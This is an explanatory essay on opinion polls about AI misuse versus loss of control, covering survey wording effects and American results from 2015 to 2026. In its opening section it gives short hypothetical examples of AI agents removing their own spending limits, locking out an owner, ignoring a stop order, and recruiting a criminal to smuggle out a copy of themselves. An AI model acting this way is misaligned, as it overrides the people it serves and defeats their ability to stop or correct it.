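# Misuse or loss of control: how the public, executives and policymakers have seen AI risk since 2015

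## Misuse, loss of control, and how surveys tell them apart

People have two main fears about artificial intelligence (AI), which specialists call misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when people use AI to do harm, such as committing fraud, launching cyberattacks or making weapons. Loss of control is when AI systems act on their own and nobody can stop them. Since the mid-2010s, pollsters have asked the public, business executives and policymakers about these fears. Which fear ranks higher depends a good deal on how the pollsters ask.

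Reading such surveys also requires separating risks to humanity from risks to a firm, and how much people worry about AI from how high a priority they give it. An executive who ranks AI among the gravest risks may be thinking of a lawsuit or a data leak. Someone who tells a pollster that AI frightens her may still base her vote on other issues, such as food prices.

### Four kinds of harm

Misuse is harm that people cause by deliberately using AI to do damage. For example, a swindler might clone a young woman's voice from a video clip, then call her father to ask for bail money. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is a Google DeepMind paper about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks. It counts harm as misuse only if the user also acts against the developer's intent. This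 definition excludes cases where a company deliberately builds a harmful product, which much of the public would probably count as misuse.

Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against human intentions and that people cannot correct or stop. On a small scale, this could happen to a shopkeeper who uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction, to manage her stock. The agent removes its own spending limit, locks her out of the account and keeps ordering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such cases require a system that can undermine control and tends to do so, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The report sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people lose control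 by relying too heavily on AI, without any system resisting them.

Malfunction is harm from AI that works badly, without a hostile user or a system escaping control. For example, an airline's chatbot quotes a refund rule that does not exist, and a passenger loses the fare. Shah and colleagues call these harms mistakes. They describe an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. When reading polls, it is better to separate the two, because a person who complains of wrong answers has expressed no view on whether AI will escape control.

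Structural harm comes from the wide adoption of AI rather than from any single user or system. For example, a translator can lose her clients to translation software even though nobody misused it and it worked as intended. Up to late 2025, the evidence on AI's effect on work was mixed. One study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that writing jobs on an online platform fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, while national studies in Denmark and the United States found no discernible effect on total employment.

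These categories overlap. Suppose a criminal orders an AI agent to break into one company's network and steal its customer records. The agent succeeds, then spreads to the company's suppliers and keeps going after the criminal tells it to stop. The theft is misuse and the spread is loss of control, but the victims may never learn which one affected them. Shah and colleagues, who describe their risk areas as neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, give the reverse case, in which an AI system with its own goals recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. A person could also instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free.

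The distinction still matters because reducing one risk can increase the other. Much safety research aims at alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A system that always obeyed its user would not escape that user's control, but it would also help a user who wanted to commit murder. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle.

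The overlap also lets a journalist describe the break-in as either a crime committed with an AI tool or an AI out of control. This choice of which cause and culprit to stress is called framing, and it affects even AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which separate groups of researchers estimated the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median (the middle answer) was 5% when the stated cause was "future AI advances" and 10% when it was human inability to control advanced AI. The second figure should not be higher, because any extinction through lost control is also an extinction through AI advances. The 2022 round produced the same two medians. Presumably researchers gave the higher figure because a more specific cause is easier to picture.

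### Specialists divide here too

Experts disagree about whether AI is the kind of thing that could escape control. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI brings about a catastrophe), surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Each rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and Field looked for statements whose ratings rose and fell together.

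Responses fell into two clusters. Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to believe that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" perspective. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" perspective, respondents who expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Across the sample, 37% agreed with the statement about tools without goals, 35% with the one about the off switch and 51% with the one about self-preservation. Safety researchers rated the off-switch statement 1.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for industry staff.

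The clusters are correlations between answers, so the survey gives no percentage of experts in either camp. The survey was also small, with replies from roughly one in ten of the people Field emailed. About ten were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. Field found that experts who knew the safety literature were less inclined to the tool view. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but scepticism could as easily cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find the worry far-fetched have little reason to read about it.

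None of the nine statements concerns misuse, which limits what the result can show. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) links the tool view to low estimates of the chance of catastrophe and the agent view to high ones, but an expert who sees AI as an obedient tool could still expect someone to use it to create a plague. Some of Field's respondents raised the point in their free-text answers. One thought the pressing danger was unethical corporations using AI, and another named slow damage to society, such as fake news and growing inequality.

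### Six ways to ask

The simplest format is to have people rate one risk. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". This is an extinction question, meaning one about whether AI could end the human race or threaten its survival. Respondents can express high concern about every risk, because their rating of one doesn't limit their rating of another. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved, more than 30% answered "substantial" or "extreme" for every scenario. The figure was 86% for deepfakes and other false information, and 73% for dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses.

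A forced-choice question makes respondents say which of two risks worries them more. This recovers the order of a person's worries and throws away their size, so a mildly uneasy respondent counts for as much as a terrified one. It also pushes mixed cases, like the criminal with the runaway agent, to one side or the other. (The term has a second meaning. As Good Authority, a political science site, explains, the Pew Research Center uses "forced choice" for a list on which people must answer every item, for instance with a yes or a no.)

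Pollsters can also ask people to choose from a list. Impatient respondents skim, so the order of the options affects their answers. Pew Research Center (2019) measured an average order effect of 3 percentage points for such questions across 21 of its surveys, and describes one case in which it reached 15 points. The list's contents also affect answers. According to Pew's guide to questionnaire design (2020), in one comparison people chose the listed issues at least slightly more often when the pollster offered them than when they had to answer unaided.

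Open questions avoid prompting people with a list of risks. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It estimated that about 9% of the public would name AI. When YouGov gave Britons a list that included AI in 2023, about 17% picked it. Most people in the 2024 survey filled all three blanks, while YouGov's respondents ticked only about two boxes. Climate change rose from 38% on the list to 58% in free answers, but AI fell despite the extra answers. Perhaps AI does not come to mind unprompted, or perhaps people think of it but feel silly writing it down. Rethink Priorities put every mention of robots or AI into one category, so the 9% covers fears of both misuse and loss of control.

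Some surveys ask for a probability, but the answers are less exact than they sound. An earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities found a median estimate of around 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. Numbers in a question very easily sway untrained respondents. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question's format, and were much lower when it included example odds of rare events. Answers also depend on the time limit, because a question without one lets people consider the distant future.

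The last format places AI among all the issues a person cares about, such as prices, health care or crime. It measures salience, which is how high the issue ranks for them, rather than how worried they say they are when a pollster raises it. Salience and worry can differ widely. The magazine The Argument (2026) found that 27% of American registered voters called extinction from AI likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues.

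### A hundred respondents, two headlines

An invented example shows how far the format alone can carry a result. A hundred people hold the following views about the two risks.

| Respondents | Misuse | Loss of control | Choice, if forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | very worried | somewhat worried | misuse |
| 20 | somewhat worried | very worried | loss of control |
| 10 | not worried | somewhat worried | loss of control |
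| 5 | somewhat worried | not worried | misuse |
| 10 | not worried | not worried | no answer |

A pollster who asks people only to rate their worry about loss of control finds that 55 + 20 + 10 = 85 are at least somewhat worried, and reports that the public fears losing control of AI. Adding a rating for misuse gives 55 + 20 + 5 = 80, so loss of control still leads. When another pollster makes the same people choose between the two, misuse wins by 60 to 30, and the headline is that the public fears misuse more than loss of control. The results differ, even though nobody's views changed, because the first pollster added "very" and "somewhat" worried together. That total hides the fact that 55 people are very worried about misuse and only 20 about loss of control.

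A rating question can also hide a change in opinion. Suppose a news story about a runaway agent makes 15 of the first 55 people very worried about loss of control, and they now put it first. The rating stays at 85 because those 15 already counted as worried, but the forced choice moves from 60–30 for misuse to a 45–45 tie. A real poll that used both formats gave results much like the example before the news story. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but 52% were more concerned about humans using AI for harm and 33% about autonomous agents.

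### The YouGov test of April 2023

YouGov's question about extinction unintentionally became a test of how wording affects answers. On 3 April 2023, 19% of respondents were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Critics in the press and on social media objected that the preceding questions had encouraged gloomy answers. YouGov had first asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then whether respondents supported a six-month pause in some AI development, quoting an open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity".

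So YouGov ran the survey again from 7 to 11 April with 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the question about superior intelligence and moved the question about a pause to after the extinction questions. The new survey first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause, and how much that concerned people. It then listed AI among nine possible causes and asked how likely each was. It asked people how concerned they were about a cause only if they had not called it impossible. For AI, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, the same 46% total as before.

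Unlike the earlier poll, the list allowed concern about AI to be compared with concern about other causes, and AI ranked fifth of nine. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66% of respondents, a pandemic 53% and climate change 52%, while an act of God (42%) and an asteroid (37%) ranked just below AI. YouGov also randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the pause question. Support was 57% for the version without the open letter or its critics' case, 61% for the original, which included the letter, and 60% for the one that added the critics' case. Only a few hundred people answered each version, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

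This answers fairly well the complaint that the run-up, with its talk of a pause and of profound risks, produced the 46%. But YouGov changed several things at once, and some of them may have had opposite effects. Removing the open letter should lower concern, while opening with the end of humanity might raise it. The margin of error was about three points, so a small effect would have gone unnoticed.

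The more serious objection is to the word "concerned", which the retest also kept. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could take the question as asking how probable the outcome was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or some mixture. Somebody who puts the chance at one in a million can truthfully be "very concerned" about human extinction. YouGov's figures suggest that respondents do distinguish likelihood from concern, since 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the totals are close, at 44% likely and 46% concerned, but the two groups may not be the same people. More strangely, only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than the 46% concerned about extinction by AI alone. YouGov attributed this to the mention of a specific cause,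 the same effect seen among the AI researchers.

In its own poll that April, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI and, separately, how likely they thought extinction from AI was. An estimated 28% worried a fair amount or more. Only 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The 28% is not strictly comparable with YouGov's 46%, since it covers every negative effect of AI, not just extinction. But worry about all of AI's effects should be more common than worry about extinction alone, so the lower figure suggests that people feel much of the concern YouGov recorded only when a pollster asks about it.

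Neither version of YouGov's question distinguishes between the two fears. Although "AI will cause" sounds like loss of control, a respondent could choose "very concerned" while picturing either machines in revolt or terrorists releasing a virus that an AI system designed for them.

### Rules for comparing polls

Changes in opinion can be safely read only from a trend series, which puts the same question to comparable samples at different dates. Early in 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI, and in April Rethink Priorities estimated 48%. Optimism is very unlikely to have grown fivefold in a few months, and the questions differed. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves and offered fewer answer options. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) provides a sounder basis for comparison because it asked core AI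 questions in February and March 2026 and repeated them that summer, each time to about 1,300 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling.

Who commissioned a poll also matters. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the consultancy Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 American adults and was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. A sponsor's cause does not make the results false, but it gives the sponsor an interest in which questions are asked and in what order, so the full questionnaire deserves more attention than the headline.

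Survey results also depend on whether respondents could choose loss of control. If a survey lists only fraud, deepfakes, job losses and errors, all the recorded worry will fall under misuse, structural harm and malfunction, and loss of control will score zero whatever people think. The opposite fault, asking only about extinction, is just as common. Such a poll cannot show that people fear runaway AI more than they fear criminals.

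## Public opinion from 2015 to 2022

In 2015 three in ten Americans had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", and few pollsters asked about it. The main American polls from the years before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 measured how many people feared particular dangers when a pollster raised them. One also measured how many people brought up those dangers themselves. In none of these polls did people have to choose between misuse and loss of control.

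### One question, asked in 2015 and 2023

From 30 March to 2 April 2015, Monmouth University polled 1,005 American adults by telephone. Interviewers described AI as the ability of machines to think and make decisions much as humans do, "sometimes referred to as computers being able to think for themselves". Several questions later, they asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". In all, 44% were very or somewhat worried and 55% were not.

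Monmouth University (2023) asked 805 adults the same question from 26 to 30 January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. This time 55% were worried and 44% were not, reversing the earlier majority.

| Answer | 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried about a threat to the human race | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |
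| AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| Thinking machines would hurt quality of life | 54% | 56% |
| Had heard a lot about recent AI developments | 12% | 35% |

The 11-point rise between Monmouth's 2015 and 2023 polls is probably not due to chance. Monmouth reported margins of error of 3.1 points for 2015 and 5.7 points for 2023, but only the 2023 figure accounts for weighting, which makes a sample less precise. Accounting for weighting in 2015 as well would widen that year's margin to about five points, and the margin on the difference between the polls would be a little under eight points.

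Americans grew more afraid of an AI catastrophe but not gloomier about AI in general, since their answers on jobs, quality of life and the balance of good and harm hardly changed. Opposition to autonomous armed drones that choose which buildings to attack also rose, from 54% to 63%. That would fit a growing unease about machines acting alone, though the nine-point change is only just outside the margin of error.

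The two interviews differed because in 2023 Monmouth added questions about ChatGPT and about students cheating with it. Just before the extinction question, interviewers also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the government regulates drugs. Mentioning a regulator for dangerous products might make people more anxious, although YouGov's retest a few months later found no sign that gloomy questions beforehand had inflated its own result.

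Two readings also cannot show when in those eight years the change came. An April 2019 poll suggests an early rise: 57% of 1,004 registered voters called AI a threat to the human race, Palmer (2019) reported in the *Daily Mail*. But people can call something a threat without worrying about it, and registered voters differ from adults as a whole. Other polls point to a later shift, at least in general unease. In Pew Research Center polls, 37% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 38% in 2022, according to Fox News. The Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) found people warier in 2023 than in 2021, even though they reported knowing no more about AI.

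Repeated questions like Monmouth's are rare because questions about technology go out of date. The Center for the Governance of AI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of opinion research, describes AI as a shifting concept and the research on attitudes to it as fragmented. A question about a 2015 product would mean little to someone interviewed in 2023. Monmouth could reuse its question because the question named no product. Without the repeat, there would be little evidence that fear for human survival had grown while other expectations had not changed.

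One of Monmouth's questions dates from 1987, when the firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do more good or more harm. That year, 39% expected more harm, close to the 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023. The share expecting more good fell from 20% in 1987 to 11% in 2015 and 9% in 2023, as more people came to expect equal amounts of good and harm.

### Thirteen problems to rate

Monmouth asked about a single catastrophe, while Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked about 13 problems. They worked at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, and had YouGov survey 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Each respondent read short descriptions of five of the problems, chosen at random, and estimated how likely each was to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years. Respondents also rated how important it was for companies and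 governments to manage each problem, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very).

The table gives the average answers from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, ordered by likelihood multiplied by importance.

| Problem | Likelihood | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69% | 2.56 |
| Data privacy | 67% | 2.62 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 69% | 2.53 |
| Cyberattacks | 66% | 2.59 |
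| Unsafe self-driving vehicles | 62% | 2.56 |
| Unemployment from automation | 62% | 2.50 |
| AI that goes against human values | 60% | 2.55 |
| Errors in diagnosing disease | 60% | 2.52 |
| US–China arms race | 60% | 2.52 |
| Bias in hiring | 60% | 2.54 |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 2.58 |
| Bias in criminal justice | 56% | 2.53 |
| Failure of critical AI systems | 55% | 2.47 |

The top four issues mostly concern what people do with AI. Cyberattacks and fake content are clear cases of misuse. Surveillance is misuse when a government or employer intends to do harm. Privacy is a less clear case, because a company can expose personal data through carelessness. Zhang and Dafoe note that all four issues were widely covered in the media at the time.

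The item closest to loss of control is AI that goes against human values, which the researchers call the problem of "value alignment". It ranked seventh. Respondents thought it six to nine points less likely than the top four, but almost as important. On importance alone it ranked sixth, just ahead of fake content. The importance scores are so close that their order means little, and they varied more between groups of respondents than between problems. Among Americans over 73, 85% called the problems very important, compared with 40% of those under 38.

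Even the value-alignment item is a weak measure of loss of control. The questionnaire in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* describes AI systems that "unintentionally make decisions that go against the values" of their users, for example by physically hurting someone. A factory robot that malfunctions and crushes a worker's hand would fit this description. The item on critical systems also describes malfunctions, in this case accidents in power grids, hospitals or the military that could kill a tenth of humanity. None of the 13 descriptions features an AI that resists being switched off, so the survey did not measure how Americans would have rated that risk.

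Surprisingly, respondents ranked the item with the most deaths last for importance. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that they rated it lower because they thought it improbable. Yet the same people put its likelihood at 55% on average, which is very high if they meant the death of a tenth of humanity within ten years. They were probably picturing smaller failures or choosing answers near the middle of the scale. Zhang and Dafoe suspect the latter in another part of the survey, and advise against taking such percentages literally.

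### AI among the world's dangers

That other part covered 15 global risks adapted from a World Economic Forum list, and each respondent was again asked about five. Harmful consequences of AI and harm from synthetic biology, such as genetic engineering, tied for the lowest likelihood, at 45%. Natural disasters were rated most likely, at 69%, followed by large cyberattacks at 68%. AI scored 2.29 for severity on a scale from 0 to 4, and only a failure to address climate change scored lower. The AI item covered "intended or unintended consequences", which combines misuse with accidents. Some fear of misuse may also have been counted under cyberattacks, which AI can assist.

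People could give AI a low ranking and still worry about it in the long run. Respondents also estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance by 2028 and an 88% chance by 2068. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected it much later, with a 50% chance by 2061, although their survey used a more demanding definition.

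Asked what such machines would mean for humanity, 34% of respondents expected a bad outcome, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Another 27% expected a good outcome, 21% expected a roughly neutral one, and 18% did not know. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people who expected the machines within a decade may have thought the danger would come later.

Zhang and Dafoe's 12% is far below the 44% Monmouth found three years earlier, but the two results are compatible because Monmouth asked about worry, while Zhang and Dafoe asked which single outcome people expected. The 12% may even include some people who expected a disaster short of extinction.

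The survey also found that 39% of men supported developing high-level machine intelligence, compared with 25% of women. Monmouth had found a similar gap in 2015, when 20% of women and 12% of men were very worried about a threat to the human race. These results run counter to some critics' description of the worry as a male preoccupation. The researcher Kate Crawford, for instance, had argued that it came easily to men who did not have to face more immediate harms such as biased algorithms. Education made a larger difference than gender in the Monmouth poll, with 54% of people with no more than a high school education worried, against 28% of college graduates.

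### What people said unprompted

All these results come from questions that named a danger. In *AI and Human Enhancement*, a Pew Research Center report, Rainie, Funk and colleagues (2022) let people name their own. They asked 10,260 American adults in November 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 37% were more concerned than excited, 18% were more excited than concerned, and 45% felt both equally. The researchers then asked the first two groups to explain their answers in their own words.

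Among the more concerned, 19% wrote about job losses, 16% about privacy, surveillance or hacking, and 12% about a loss of human connection. AI becoming too powerful and people misusing it each came up in 8% of answers, relying on it too much in 7%, and its flaws and failures in 6%. A fifth of this group gave no answer.

Misuse and loss of control tied, well behind jobs and privacy. Misuse would probably have ranked ahead of loss of control if the researchers had counted hacking as misuse. The numbers are also small, since 8% of the concerned group is about 3% of all adults. More people might have raised either fear if the researchers had also asked the 45% with mixed feelings. The researchers also asked what concerned people most, so someone with several fears may have written down only one.

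Far more people said they were worried about a danger when a pollster named it. AI Impacts' list of American surveys includes a 2022 poll by the research organisation MITRE and the pollster Harris, in which 78% of 2,050 people were concerned about malicious uses of AI.

| Danger | Volunteered in 2021, by those more concerned than excited | Accepted when a pollster named it |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 19% | 73% thought machines would hurt jobs and the economy (Monmouth University, 2023) |
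| Misuse | 8% | 78% were concerned about malicious use (AI Impacts, 2022 poll) |
| AI too powerful | 8% | 55% worried about a threat to the human race (Monmouth University, 2023) |

The questions about misuse and loss of control covered harms of very different severity, so the large lead for misuse in the right-hand column may not mean that people feared it more. A person who dreads scam calls can be concerned about malicious use, while Monmouth's question required worry about the end of humanity. A fair comparison would need dangers of similar size, such as an engineered plague and an AI system that nobody can shut down.

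The fears people reported when prompted may well have been sincere, but the gap between the columns suggests that few people were thinking about either misuse or loss of control in 2021.

### Did the fear come from science fiction?

One explanation for early fears of AI is that people got them from films. In the Pew survey, 2% of respondents who were more excited than concerned wrote that many fears were misplaced because of unrealistic portrayals in science fiction and popular culture.

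People's understanding of what counts as AI gives the idea some support. Zhang and Dafoe showed 493 of their respondents ten technologies, all of which use AI or related methods, and asked which ones used AI. More than half ticked each of four technologies: robots that interact with humans (64%), virtual assistants such as Siri (63%), driverless cars (56%) and drones without a human controller (53%). Only 36% ticked Google Search, and 28% ticked film and book recommendations from Netflix and Amazon. People apparently pictured machines that talk or move by themselves. Carelessness accounts for part of the result, because even in a group asked which technologies used robotics, only 62% ticked the robots that interact with humans.

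In Monmouth's first poll, in 2015, 47% of people who had heard nothing about recent AI developments were worried about a threat to the human race, compared with 44% of those who had heard a lot. Following the news on AI therefore made little difference. The fear could have come from films, from the warnings that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had been giving, or from the interviewer's own description of computers that think for themselves. One woman in her sixties told Pew that "robots can end up making decisions that we have no control over", and said she had read this from scientists.

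Zhang and Dafoe tested whether mentioning robots changed people's answers, using a statement from a 2017 European Union survey that robots and AI "require careful management". They randomly showed people a version about AI, robots or both, and found no significant difference. Overall, 82% agreed, compared with 88% in the European survey. This was a weak test of whether robots in particular frightened people, though, since people can want careful management of a technology they don't fear.

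The worries people most often raised unprompted were about losing jobs and privacy, and science fiction is a poor explanation for those. It may well have shaped what people imagined when an interviewer mentioned machines threatening humanity, but none of these polls asked where their ideas about AI came from.

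## American opinion from 2023 to 2026

Americans' fear that AI will end the human race fell between 2023 and late 2024, then returned to its earlier level by mid-2025. By September 2026, clear majorities told pollsters that AI could threaten humanity. But when one pollster made people choose which worried them more, more chose humans using AI to do harm than AI agents acting on their own.

### The extinction question after April 2023

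The best record of the change is a question YouGov has asked several times about concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The series starts with YouGov (2023) on 3 April, and YouGov (2023) asked again on 20 November. The late 2024 figure comes from Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a summary of YouGov's results for marketers. The two later readings are from YouGov (2025).

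| Date | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | 1 point |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | 3 points |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | 4 points |
| March 2025 | – | 37% | 4 points |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | 4 points |

YouGov reported a margin of error of about four points for June 2025. The other margins are estimates scaled from it by sample size, and the March estimate assumes a sample about as large as June's.

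The ten-point fall from April 2023 to late 2024 is well outside the margin of error of about four points for a difference between those two polls. The recovery is less certain, because chance alone could produce a difference nearly as large as the six-point rise in concern between March and June 2025. The June reading is also too close to both 2023 readings to show whether fear had returned to its old level or stopped a little short. These margins assume random samples, but YouGov uses a panel of people who have signed up to take surveys and weights their answers to match the population, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

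Other questions make the dip more believable. In an annual survey by the polling company Gallup and Bentley University, 40% of Americans said in 2023 that AI does more harm than good. The figure was 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). As in YouGov's series, the share fell and then rose, though its low point came later. YouGov also found that the share of Americans expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.

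Between April and November 2023, the share of Americans who were not at all concerned grew from 17% to 23%, while the share who were concerned barely changed. Some people who had been mildly doubtful or undecided in April had apparently dismissed the idea by November.

Two polls give no sign that concern about extinction fell because millions of people tried chatbots and came to find the idea far-fetched. In late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all adults. YouGov had found the same pattern in its April 2023 retest, where 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, against 37% of those who never used them. Age may account for part of this, because young people were also the most worried about extinction. Even so, familiarity could have calmed people over time.

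YouGov also found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons or an engineered virus, so this figure should be left out of the series on AI, even to fill a gap.

### Liberals and conservatives move apart

In 2023, similar shares of liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were concerned that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

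Liberals make up about a quarter of American adults, so a 19-point rise among them adds nearly five points to the national figure. If moderates had not changed their minds since 2023, a rough estimate of the national figure in September 2026 would be 50%, a little higher than when the series began. Moderates may well have changed their minds, though, which would change the estimate.

Views on how serious AI's risks are also differ by party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

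Less than two years earlier, Democrats had trusted AI more than Republicans did. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). Donald Trump returned to the presidency soon afterwards, promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings that it might destroy humanity. Democrats may have grown suspicious of a technology they associated with him. But if voters were simply following their own party, conservatives should have become less worried, and they did not. The warnings of 2026 may have raised fear among everyone, with Trump's reassurance cancelling the effect among his supporters, but a poll that records only totals cannot separate the two influences.

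If the explanation is partisan, some of the concern about extinction may be closer to a fear of misuse than of machines escaping control. A liberal's distrust of the government and the technology companies in charge of AI could lead her to answer that AI might end humanity.

### The choice between people and AI agents

In a poll released on 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked American adults whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. More chose humans, by 52% to 33%. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

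The 19-point gap is too wide to explain by chance. Even with only 500 respondents, a small sample for a national poll, the margin of error on the gap would be about ten points.

In the same poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac led its headline with the combined 73%. Since this 73% and the 52% who were more worried about what people would do with AI add up to 125%, at least 25% of Americans must have given both answers. The true share is probably a good deal higher.

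Both options in Quinnipiac's forced-choice question describe harm "to humanity", so the question compares dangers of roughly the same size, unlike the older questions about misuse and loss of control.

The options also differ in breadth and familiarity. "Humans" covers anyone who might do harm with AI, including criminals, foreign armies and the companies that build it. Many respondents may have had those companies in mind, since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The other option, "autonomous AI agents", is a technical phrase that some people may never have heard. Someone who knows AI agents only as programs that book restaurant tables might find the idea of one harming humanity silly. Both differences favour the misuse option, and wording such as "AI systems that nobody can switch off" might have produced a closer result.

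More Americans in the poll put misuse first, but the question forced a choice and did not measure how much more misuse worried them. The poll therefore does not quite support the statement by Brian O'Neill, an associate dean of computing at Quinnipiac, that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

Quinnipiac has no obvious stake in the results. The university pays for its own polls, according to the methods statement published with a July survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). It weights its samples by region, gender, age, education, race, party and 2024 presidential vote, which guards against overstating worry about AI because a sample includes too many Democrats.

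Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll followed a run of public warnings about rogue AI agents, which the poll's release mentions in its opening sentence. If anything, that timing should have made Americans more likely to rank loss of control above misuse by people.

### What separate ratings found

CBS News asked about the two fears separately that month, so people did not have to rank them. In its *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use them to do harm. The poll also found optimism about scientific advances from AI and concern about jobs, with pessimism stronger overall.

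These ratings support Quinnipiac's result. Ratings and forced choices can put two risks in different orders, but misuse led in both formats, in polls that different organisations ran within two weeks of each other. The ratings also show that more Americans worry about AI acting alone than the third who chose AI agents in Quinnipiac's poll.

For a third September poll, commissioned by Politico, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults online how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The poll ran from 13 to 15 September and had a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. News reports rounded the 63% total up to two thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

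The answers are hard to interpret because they combine two scales. "Moderate" and "significant" describe the size of a risk, while "almost certain" describes how sure the respondent is. Someone who believes that any sufficiently powerful technology *could* destroy humanity might also pick the top answer without expecting that AI will. "Moderate" is an easy choice for respondents without strong views, and excluding it lowers the total to 37%.

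The Argument's survey found a lower figure, with 27% of registered voters calling extinction from AI likely. It covered 3,008 voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The ten-point difference between the two polls is not evidence of a rise over the summer, because they used different questions and one covered only registered voters.

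*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), an article in the online magazine *Futurism*, reported the Politico results under a headline that overstated them. The poll measured people's estimates of risk, not their fear, and someone can consider a risk moderate without being terrified of it. The word "now" also implies that opinion has changed, which a single poll cannot show.

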